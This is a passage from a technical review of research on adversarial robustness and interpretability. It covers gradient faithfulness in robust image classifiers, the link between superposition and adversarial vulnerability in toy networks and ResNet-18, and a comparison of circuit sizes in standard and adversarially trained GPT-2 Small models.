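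Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, relate the gradient to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. A linear classifier has one flat boundary, and the gradient is normal (at right angles) to that boundary everywhere. Wang and colleagues consider this direction the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier's decision. A deep network with piecewise-linear units has a boundary made of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image may be normal to the extension of one of these pieces beyond the actual boundary.

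This is less of a problem if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose that it changes by at most λ per unit of distance, that *x*′ is the nearest point on the boundary, and that *n* is the gradient there, which is normal to the boundary. Then

$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

Robust training tends to make λ smaller, but it also moves the boundary further away, so we can't tell from the bound alone whether the gradient gets closer to the normal. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the two on ImageNet, using several attacks to find a nearby boundary point. It averaged 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 0.41 for one trained against L2 changes of length 3, and 2.25 and 1.61 for two trained under L∞. Wang and colleagues can't have scaled the gradients to length 1, because two vectors of that length can differ by at most 2. The difference therefore also shrinks when robust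 training makes both gradients shorter, so these figures probably overstate the improvement.

If this account is right, the robust gradient is faithful only in a narrow sense, because it shows approximately which small change would flip the decision. Researchers can also get this information from a standard network by searching for its decision boundary. Wang and colleagues did this by combining the gradients along a line from the image to the nearest boundary point they could find. On the standard ResNet-50, the share of pixels inside a hand-drawn box around the object that counted in favour of the label was 0.87, compared with 0.51 for integrated gradients, the usual method of this kind. But only 0.54 of the map's total weight fell inside the box, less than the 0.60 for the robust network's plain gradient. As with the earlier heatmap scores, a box shows only where the object is, and Wang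 and colleagues found that many boxes were too large or missed relevant objects. Their analysis doesn't cover feature visualisation.

*Off-manifold robustness*, the explanation that *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* gives, can be stated as an equivalence. When small random noise *u* with variance σ² in every direction hits an input, the output changes by about ⟨∇*f*, *u*⟩, and the average squared change is σ²‖∇*f*‖². If the noise points only off the manifold, the average is σ²‖∇*f*_off‖², where ∇*f*_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Dividing the second by the first gives

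$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

This is the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. A model's gradient therefore lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the model is relatively insensitive to changes off it.

Robustness penalties treat all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why they have this effect. The suggested reason is that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, but can lose sensitivity off the manifold without raising training loss. Measurements on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. As the penalty grew, the networks first became less sensitive off the manifold while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With a larger penalty, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate penalty strengths.

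In the same account, the signal is the part of an image that carries information about the class, and the distractor is the part that is independent of the class. The best possible classifier, one that made full use of the true distribution of images, would have no gradient on the distractor. If robust networks approximate this classifier, their gradients should show what is informative about the class. That would be a substantial kind of faithfulness, but the argument rests partly on a hypothesis and doesn't apply to every dataset. When a dataset has many varied classes, the background may predict the class, so even the best possible classifier's gradient could cover the whole image.

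### A picture of the classifier or of the images

To judge how natural the gradients looked, the same study compared them with gradients from a diffusion model, a network that generates images and contains none of the classifier's computation. The two resembled each other, so the readable structure may come from an image prior, meaning information the classifier has learned about what images look like, and have little to do with how it chooses a class.

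Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, support this objection with a simple fact about classifiers. Most turn their logits *f*ᵢ(*x*) into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

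Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit leaves the classifier's predictions exactly the same, but it adds ∇*g* to each logit's gradient. For example, if *c* is the pixel values of a picture of a cat and *g*(*x*) = ⟨*c*, *x*⟩, this adds the picture to every logit's gradient.

If a network's predictions don't determine its logit gradient, something else must explain why the gradient usually has structure. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also act as an implicit model of how likely an image is within each class. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with penalties that made this implicit model better or worse. They then created images by following each network's logit gradients and asked an independent classifier to identify them. It recognised 59.47% of the ordinary network's images, 72.75% when the implicit model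 was better and 16.40% when it was worse. The network with the worse implicit model still classified 74.87% of real test images correctly, compared with 78.01% for the ordinary one, so readability fell sharply with only a modest loss of accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect to improving the implicit model, but they didn't test this.

Another of their results should make people cautious about masking tests. They removed the pixels that a gradient ranked as least relevant and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the images. It did better when the gradient came from a network with a better image model, or with a penalty on large gradients, than when the gradient was its own. A map can apparently pass such a test by correctly identifying what matters in the images, even if it isn't derived from the network it is supposed to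 explain.

Using the gradient of the loss answers part of the objection, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and adding *g* doesn't change it. Kim and colleagues used loss gradients throughout, and Shah and colleagues got the same pattern with them. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients can mislead too, because adding a very fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while barely changing its value. A penalty on the size of the gradient would discourage such a ripple. Adversarial training does so less directly, because a shallow ripple hardly raises the worst-case loss.

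The BlockMNIST results answer this objection better. The crossed square appears in every image, so a gradient that only reflected what the images look like should show it as clearly as the digit, but the robust networks' gradients leave it out. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* reports a similar test, in which a letter "A" that carried no information about the class was added to every handwritten digit. Both the standard and robust networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network. In these cases, what the robust network has learned about images is largely limited to the part that separates the classes.

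Ganz and colleagues found that training networks to have readable gradients makes them more robust, which also suggests that these gradients are related to how the network behaves. Noack and colleagues trained networks to match gradients taken from robust models. This also made the gradients smaller, which improves robustness by itself, but it improved robustness more than a method that only shrinks them. The direction of the gradient therefore seems to affect how a network behaves.

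These replies are strongest where the experimenters built the images themselves, because in a photograph the object is usually both the most recognisable thing and the most informative one. A good image prior and a faithful explanation would then produce much the same picture. The evidence suggests that a robust image classifier's gradient is a reasonable guide to where the classifier is sensitive, and a better guide than a standard classifier's gradient to which pixels produced the prediction. The gradient doesn't show how the layers in between combine those pixels into a decision. The experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used image classifiers, so they provide no direct evidence about language models.

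### Faithful to one model

Even a completely faithful gradient describes only the network it comes from. On BlockMNIST, the standard and robust networks had the same accuracy, so their test scores could not reveal that they differed. Yet the robust network's gradient shows almost no sensitivity in the null block, while the standard network is plainly sensitive there. A researcher who used the robust network as a proxy for the standard one would conclude that small changes to the null block don't matter, which would be true only of the robust network. An attacker could exploit that mistake.

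## Whether robust models pack fewer features together

To find out how a network turns pixels into a decision, researchers have to interpret its layers, and superposition makes this hard. If adversarial training reduced superposition, that would be a reason to prefer robust models regardless of how their visualizations look. Simple arithmetic suggests that it should, and experiments on toy networks mostly support this. On real image classifiers, however, results from two groups seem to contradict each other.

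### How overlaps add up

The standard toy network takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, multiplies it by a matrix *W* to squeeze it into *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then uses the same matrix to rebuild the list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and *b* is a learned offset for each feature. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and each row of *W*ᵀ*W* shows how much each input feature contributes to one output feature. If all the directions were at right angles, the first row would be (1, 0, 0, 0, …). *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the row under superposition as something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …).

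Suppose that 100 features share 20 dimensions, and that the first feature overlaps with each of the others by 0.2 or −0.2. On an ordinary input, perhaps three of the others are active at 0.5. Each shifts the first feature's reading by 0.1, so the false reading is at most 0.3, and an offset of −0.3 removes it. An attacker starts from a blank input and changes each of the other 99 features by just 0.05, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 to the first feature's reading, for a total of 0.99. After the offset, the reading is still 0.69, even though the feature is absent. If the same 99 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a false reading of about 0.1, which the offset would remove.

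The figure of 0.2 is about the least overlap possible for this many features. If every direction has length 1, the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W* add up to *n*. At most *m* of them are nonzero, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least *n*²/*m*. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum, so the squares in a row add up to at least *n*/*m* on average, which is 5 here. The feature's own entry contributes 1, leaving 4 for the other 99, or about 0.2² each.

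An attacker who can change the input by an L2 length of *r* shifts the reading most by moving along the row, and the shift is *r* times the row's length. This shift is *r* without overlap and about √5 *r* (2.24*r*) with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Overlap multiplies the squared error by *n*/*m*, the number of features per dimension.

An attacker can change a deep network's input pixels but can't set its features directly. Gorton and Lewis argue that the attack can still build up from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

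### Does crowding make a network vulnerable?

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests this idea on the toy network. The researchers varied the sparsity of the data, the probability that a feature is zero. Sparse features are seldom active together, so the network can pack in more of them. An attacker could change each input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks often failed on very sparse data because a ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back. The researchers therefore used the weights to work out the best attack on each feature, then used the most damaging one.

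Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers measured this number by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions, *m*. The sum roughly counts the features the network represents, because each of these has a direction of length close to 1, while ignored features have lengths close to 0.

This result is only a correlation, and critics have offered another explanation. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more to work with, which might make it easier to attack however it arranges those features.

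The measure has also drawn criticism because it can rise without any change in how the features are packed. In a ReLU classifier without offsets, for example, doubling a layer's weights quadruples their squares but leaves the predicted class unchanged. This problem rules out using the measure on ordinary classifiers. It doesn't affect the toy network, which has to reproduce its input at the right scale and couldn't do so if its weights were doubled.

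A third objection is that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though a narrow layer has less room for features. Defenders of the superposition account reply that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. That seems right for the network as a whole. But if a narrow layer has to carry as much information about an image as a wide one, it must carry more per neuron, so the objection still has some force for single layers. Depth and width change together in these comparisons, so it is hard to isolate the effect of narrowness.

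The explanation that more features simply give the attacker more to work with is easier to test. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier whose input holds evidence for several classes. The network squeezes this evidence into a few dimensions and then has to pick the class with the most. Both steps are linear, so they could derive the best attack exactly. To push an input from class *a* towards class *b*, the attacker should change it in the direction

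$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a)$$

where *W*ₑ is the matrix that squeezes the evidence and *w* is the direction along which the network reads a class. Each piece of evidence changes in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two class directions. Projected gradient attacks, which know nothing of this formula, found almost the same changes. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction and random directions score about 0.

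When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempts to attack it failed. Stevinson and colleagues then varied the number of classes and dimensions and recorded the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack. This share can be below 100% even without crowding, because inputs that the network gets wrong without an attack also lower it.

| Accuracy under attack with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
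|---|---|---|---|---|
| two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Under attack, the network with eight classes in two dimensions is right 11.1% of the time, and the one with ten classes in five dimensions is right 87.2% of the time. The second network is far more robust despite having more classes, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation. In an independent replication with longer training and a stronger attack, the same two networks were right 18.7% and 70.5% of the time, a smaller but still large difference.

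The best attacks on a network depend on how its features are arranged as well as how crowded they are. Suppose two networks each represent three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 pointing east and class 2 pointing north. In the first network, class 3 points north-east, so it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. In the second, class 3 points south-east, and the same attack sharply reduces that evidence.

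### Does robustness reduce crowding?

These experiments show that superposition can make a network vulnerable. It doesn't follow that making a network robust reduces its superposition, which the case for studying robust models depends on. A network might instead become robust by rearranging its features or by fixing some other weakness.

The first attempt to reduce superposition through adversarial training was discouraging. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports a brief trial that reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attack was 80% as long as the input, which is a large change. The researchers thought stronger attacks might work better but didn't pursue the idea, partly because of the cost.

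Gorton and Lewis studied this with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 ordinary networks at different sparsities and attacked each with a little random noise followed by one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. The dip may occur because ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so activating one feature can't make its opposite appear active.

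Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks at the same sparsities on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data, so adversarial training must have caused the difference. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about half as large in the robust network. Many of the robust networks also withstood attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

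Researchers don't know the true features of real networks, so they can't count them or measure their overlaps directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a proxy. They took four ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and three against L2 perturbations of size 1, 3 and 5 respectively. For each network, they trained SAEs on the outputs of its four main stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. At each setting, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

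They argue that superposition should raise this error because the SAE has more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and closely packed features are hard to tell apart. They say they can't think of any change in the network, other than a reduction in superposition, that would lower the error.

A low reconstruction error from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can mean that a layer's features overlap less, but it can also mean just that the layer's activations are less varied. If a layer's activations varied along only eight directions, all at right angles, an SAE with eight active features could reconstruct them perfectly. The same SAE would do badly on a second layer whose activations varied along 100 such directions at once, although neither layer has any superposition. A network that has learned to ignore many patterns in its input could easily have less varied activations.

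Gorton and Lewis also compared attacked images with clean ones and found that a projected gradient attack raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage from 126 to 351. They had predicted an increase because they thought attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But a one-step attack hardly changed the number, and an SAE may need extra features to describe any unfamiliar activation. They couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

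### Counting effective features

Bereska had earlier proposed training robust and standard models on the same tasks and comparing their internals. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, carry out part of that plan with a different measure. They train an SAE on a layer, add up how strongly each of its features activates over many inputs, and divide by the total to get that feature's share *p*ᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

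$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four. If one accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing *F*, the effective number of features, by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer effectively represents more features than it has neurons. In 100 toy networks, superposition estimated this way had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed from the networks' weights.

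Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of several kinds and sizes against projected gradient attacks of increasing strength. On tasks with two classes, *F* rose to as much as twice its original value, which suggests that robustness doesn't always require less superposition. On tasks with ten classes, *F* fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised *F* and stronger training lowered it.

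Network size had a similar effect. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one already short of capacity has to drop features.

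In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle layers, and rose to as much as four times its original value in the deep layers. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

They can't explain some exceptions to the general pattern. For instance, some fully connected networks had fewer features on a two-class task than on a three-class one. They consider their counts useful for comparing networks analysed in the same way, but warn against reading them as literal numbers of features. Their statistics also combine counts from clean and attacked images, which sometimes differed a lot. If attacks activate extra features, as in the experiment by Gorton and Lewis, part of an apparent increase could come from the attacked images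 rather than from a change in the network.

### Whether the two ResNet-18 results conflict

One group found signs of less superposition in robust ResNet-18 networks, and the other found up to four times as many effective features in the deep layers of a robust ResNet-18. The two experiments have little in common besides the architecture.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
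| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| SAE dictionary | 8 times the layer's width | 4 times the layer's width |
| How the SAE limits active features | fixed number per activation | penalty on total activity |
| Measure | reconstruction error | evenness of use across features |
| Robust compared with standard | lower error | fewer effective features in early layers, more in deep ones |

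The difference in datasets might be enough to reconcile these results. A ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity when distinguishing a thousand classes than when distinguishing ten. By Bereska and colleagues' account, adversarial training should then reduce the number of features on ImageNet and increase it on CIFAR-10, at least in the deep layers. This is a reasonable guess, but it explains the results after the fact, and Bereska and colleagues' experiments didn't include ImageNet.

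The two measures could also give conflicting results for a single network. Reconstruction error with a fixed number of active features depends largely on how many features each image needs, while *F* depends on how many the network uses over the whole dataset. For example, a layer that uses a different one of 100 features for each image is easier to reconstruct with eight active features than a layer that uses 15 features from the same set of 20 for every image, but it has a much higher *F*. Adversarial training could move a layer towards the first pattern, which would lower the error and raise *F*.

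Differences in the SAEs add further doubt. A fixed penalty suppresses more features when activations are small, so a change in their scale could alter *F* unless researchers correct for it. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations before training their SAEs. Applying both measures to the same standard and robust networks, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, would show whether the dataset or the measure accounts for the disagreement. Until then, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that robust image classifiers have less superposition.

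Bereska and colleagues take the increases they found as evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong in general, because the toy experiments show that packing features together can cause vulnerability and that the arrangement of the features also matters. A network could add features and still become more robust if it reduced the overlaps that attackers exploit most. It could also become more robust for reasons unrelated to superposition.

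An experiment with vision transformers, another kind of image classifier, makes this last possibility more plausible. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the correlation fell to 0.16. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a small attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

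Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is more than a lack of capacity. But in the same figures, removing most of the overlap in the last layer did almost nothing to protect the network. Earlier layers may still have had plenty of superposition for the attack to exploit. The attack may also have switched to another weakness, and they accept that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Training a network to be robust therefore doesn't necessarily reduce its superposition much.

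### Which features disappear

Where adversarial training does reduce superposition, what happens to the missing features matters for interpreting the network. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the network stops representing its non-robust features, so fewer features have to share the same space.

The experiments use the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the first, all the features had the same distribution, and robust networks dropped more of them than standard ones. Elimadi compared the networks at four sparsities between 0.78 and 0.90, a range chosen because robust networks consistently dropped more features there. At 0.98 and above, both kinds of network kept all the features. Because the range was chosen this way, the result shows that the effect occurs at some sparsities but not how common it is. It also doesn't show that the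 dropped features were non-robust, because nothing distinguished one feature from another before training.

In the second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the values of the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four sparsities, the adversarially trained network dropped the 70 non-robust features and no others. At the two higher sparsities, the standard network dropped none, so adversarial training made it harmful to represent features that were otherwise worth representing.

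The chosen strengths largely guarantee this result, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. At a sparsity of 0.9, an average input contains about three active strong features with values near 5.7 and seven active weak ones with values near 0.19. The attacker may change the input by up to 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9. The seven weak features together have a length of about 0.5, so the attacker can erase all of them at once without reaching this limit. Erasing a single strong feature would take a change about six times the limit.

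Dropping the weak features also barely raises the network's loss, which is the squared error, because they make up only about 0.3% of the squared signal. Under attack, their values are mostly noise chosen by the attacker. Their removal is therefore unsurprising, but the experiment shows that adversarial training reliably removes all the weak features without removing any of the strong ones.

The toy network provides less support for the claim that real classifiers lose their non-robust features. It has no labels, so a feature's importance depends only on its strength. In a real classifier, even a faint pattern can predict the label very well, so dropping it would reduce accuracy. Elimadi describes the construction as an approximation and says the idea still needs testing on real networks.

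Elimadi also reports that the features the network dropped had worse overlaps than those it kept. This result is harder to interpret than the count, because the formula as printed compares the network's 20 hidden dimensions with one another rather than its 100 features.

### Simpler because it contains less

The lower bound on overlap explains why a crowded network may have to drop features. If 100 features of equal length are already spread evenly over 20 dimensions, no rearrangement can reduce their total squared overlap. The network can make some overlaps negative, and ReLU makes those less harmful, but to reduce the total it has to represent some features more weakly or not at all. After dropping 70 features, Elimadi's robust network still had 30 in 20 dimensions, so it had less superposition but still had some.

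If a robust network is easier to interpret because it has fewer features, it lacks part of the standard network's computation. Missing features could also explain the lower SAE error in robust ResNet-18 networks. They would fit the loss of accuracy that usually comes with strong adversarial training, such as the 18 percentage points that Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet. If the missing features helped the standard network classify ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features do, an explanation of the robust network leaves out part of what makes the standard one accurate.

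Someone who uses the robust network as a proxy for the standard one would therefore need to know which of the standard network's features the robust network lacks. SAE error can't identify them, and neither can a count of effective features, because two networks can have equal counts but share few features.

Bereska and colleagues also found increases. If deep layers gain features while the network's gradients become easier to read, having fewer features can't be the general reason robust networks are legible. They suggest that adversarial training may replace shortcuts with richer features closer to the ones people use, or that robust networks are easier to interpret only when they have lost features. To find out what changes, they propose training a single SAE on a standard and a robust network together. With one dictionary for both, researchers could see which features the networks share,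 which only the standard network uses and which adversarial training has added.

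## Whether robust models have smaller circuits

Even if a robust network has fewer or cleaner features, it can have a great many connections between them to trace. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, explains that the parts of a language model communicate through a shared vector with too few dimensions to give every feature its own direction. Two features that never interact on real text can therefore look strongly connected. These apparent connections, called "interference weights", do nothing useful, but they make the computation hard to read even when every feature is clear.

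Bereska's 2024 proposal, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, called for comparing the circuits of standard and robust models but reported no results. Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) makes a comparison of this kind in GPT-2 Small. It uses the size of a behaviour's circuit to measure how hard the behaviour is to understand.

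### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

Elimadi continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens of web text. One copy received ordinary training, while for the other six, part of the loss came from text under attack. The attacker could shift each token's embedding vector by a limited L2 distance and had ten gradient steps to find the most damaging shift. For the main robust model, the limit was 10% of the average embedding length, and attacked text made up half of the loss.

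Elimadi first rejected two of the six versions because a ten-step attack raised their loss noticeably more than a one-step attack did. Elimadi then chose the main robust model from the remaining four because its loss rose least under attack. The ten-step attack raised its loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the standard model. This means the attack divides the probability of the correct next token by a geometric average of about 1.4 in the robust model and about 5.2 in the standard one.

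The two models also had to be equally good at the task, which is to name a sentence's indirect object, such as Ann in the earlier example where Tom gives her the keys. Half of the test sentences name the giver first and half name the recipient first, so a model that always chose the first name would score 50%. The standard model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.6% of sentences, and the robust model did so in 99.4%.

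Elimadi had first tried to train both models from scratch, but even the standard one reached only 55.4% on this task. The experiment therefore shows what adversarial training does to an existing circuit. A language model trained adversarially from the start might learn a different circuit.

### Finding the circuits

The computational graph of GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward blocks and 32,491 edges (the connections between components). A researcher could replace the signal on each edge in turn and see how the output changes, but that would take one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the score of an edge from component *u* to component *v* as

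$$(a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_v}$$

Here *a*ᵤ is the output of *u* on the original sentence, and *a*′ᵤ is its output on the version with the names swapped. The derivative, taken on the original sentence, is how fast the model's preference *Y* for the correct name changes with the input to *v*.

This estimate fails where the derivative is close to zero. Suppose a signal goes from 0 on the swapped sentence to 2 on the original, and the preference rises one for one with the signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays level. Replacing the signal would lower the preference by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the edge scores zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a variant that averages the slope along a straight line between the two inputs. With five points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average slope is 0.4 and the score is 0.8, much closer to the true effect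 of 1. Elimadi used this variant with five points.

The circuit keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and its faithfulness is the recovered share *F* defined earlier. If the whole model favours the right name by 3 on the original sentence and by −3 on the swapped one, and the circuit favours it by 2.1, then

$$F = \frac{2.1-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.85$$

Elimadi counts something as a circuit only if it scores at least 0.85. That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because a circuit with no preference between the two names scores 0.5 on this scale.

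### Fewer features, but not always fewer edges

The robust model's features did look simpler. Elimadi trained SAEs on the activations that enter the eighth block of each model. The SAE error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and all three of its training runs had lower error than any of the three for the standard model. On the sentences about names, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant words in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the standard one.

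The number of active features fell fairly steadily across the six robust models as they became more robust, but SAE error followed robustness less closely. Two of the models lost almost the same amount under attack (0.494 and 0.495), yet their SAE errors differed by about 70% of the gap between the standard model and the main robust one. Elimadi also found, without using an SAE, that the robust models' activations vary along fewer strong directions, so the change isn't specific to SAEs. This finding also fits the less interesting explanation of low SAE error raised earlier, that the activations are less varied.

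The results for circuits were more complicated. Elimadi tested circuits at a fixed set of sizes and recorded the first size that reached each level of faithfulness. As a check, Elimadi also tested a second pair of models trained on FineWeb, a different collection of web text.

| Edges needed to reach | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
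| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard model, FineWeb | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust model, FineWeb | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 85% the two circuits are the same size, although a researcher counting features would have expected the robust model's to be smaller, since it has a quarter fewer active features than the standard model. The robust model needs a quarter as many edges as the standard model at 90% and an eighth as many at 95%. All four robust models that passed the attack check have this advantage, needing 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. The standard model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but this result is less reliable because it reverses on FineWeb.

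The full curves for the first pair show where the difference comes from.

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F*, standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| *F*, robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 edges, about 3% of the graph, both models recover most of the behaviour. In the standard model, the next 7,000 edges add only four percentage points. In the robust model, another 1,000 edges recover most of the remainder. Adversarial training therefore seems to have greatly shortened the long tail of weak contributions while barely changing the size of the main part of the mechanism. This makes the robust model much more useful for a nearly complete account of how GPT-2 Small picks the name than for a rough one, where it helps little. Nearly complete accounts are still large, though. Few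 people would try to read 2,000 edges, and 16,000 is about half of the network.

### How firm the numbers are

The ratios of four and eight look more precise than they are. The standard model recovers 0.89 with 2,000 edges, just short of the 90% mark, so its circuit is recorded at the next size on the grid. Since the true crossing can lie anywhere between two grid sizes, the ratio at 90% could be anywhere from about two to about eight.

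The ratio at 95% also depends on using the smallest circuit that reaches the target. The robust model's recovery falls from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000 before it rises again. If recovery had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard one 16,000. The robust circuit would still be smaller, but by only one step on the grid.

The curve is also odd at its smallest circuit size, where only the top-ranked edge keeps its original value and both models score about −0.97. Restoring that one edge pushes the preference almost as far toward the wrong answer as restoring the whole network pushes it toward the right one. Elimadi suggests that ranking edges by absolute score lets in edges that work against the right answer, and leaves a signed ranking to future work. A better ranking might find much smaller circuits in one or both models,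 so Elimadi claims only to have compared the smallest circuits that one fixed algorithm recovers.

Elimadi ran that algorithm only once per model, on 200 sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), whose tests include the same task in GPT-2 Small, reports that the method finds significantly different circuits when researchers resample the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that circuits found on resampled data can also be less faithful to the model. Because the standard model's curve is flat, a shift of two or three points would move its 90% crossing by thousands of edges. Four robust models passed the check, which gives some protection against a lucky sample, but Elimadi compared all four with the same standard model. The only other standard model is in the FineWeb pair.

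The result also rests on one matched task. Elimadi tested a second, Greater-Than, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should favour numbers above 41. The score is the probability the model gives to suitable years minus the probability it gives to the others. It was 0.671 for the standard model and 0.442 for the robust one, and it fell as the models became more robust, so Elimadi doesn't treat Greater-Than as a fair test of circuit size. Even if it were, its curves are less favourable to the robust model. Both models reach 85% with 128 edges and 90% with 256, and the robust model needs fewer edges only at 95%, with 2,000 against 8,000.

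The drop on Greater-Than also casts some doubt on how well the two models match on names. Both are close to 100% accurate on that task, which can hide a difference in how far each model scores the right answer above the alternatives. Elimadi's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody has repeated the experiment. It is reasonable evidence that embedding attacks shorten the tail of one circuit in one small model, but weak evidence about robust language models in general.

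### Whether it is the same circuit

Elimadi compares how many edges the two models need but doesn't report which edges they share. Two circuits of 1,000 edges could be nearly identical or almost entirely different. Even within one model, the overlap can be modest. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how language models represent causation, scored edges with and without worked examples in the prompt, and the two sets of 1,000 highest-scoring edges had 51% in common. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 Small would share about 3%.

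Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether adversarial training simplified the circuit or replaced it. If it kept the main edges and removed the less important ones, the robust circuit would be a good summary of the standard one. If it moved the behaviour to other attention heads, the robust circuit would describe a mechanism the standard model doesn't use. Elimadi's models suit this comparison because they share an architecture and a starting checkpoint, so every edge in one has a counterpart in the other. A researcher could keep only the robust model's 1,000 edges in the standard model and measure *F*. That would be a better test than counting shared edges, since *Have Faith in Faithfulness* shows that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

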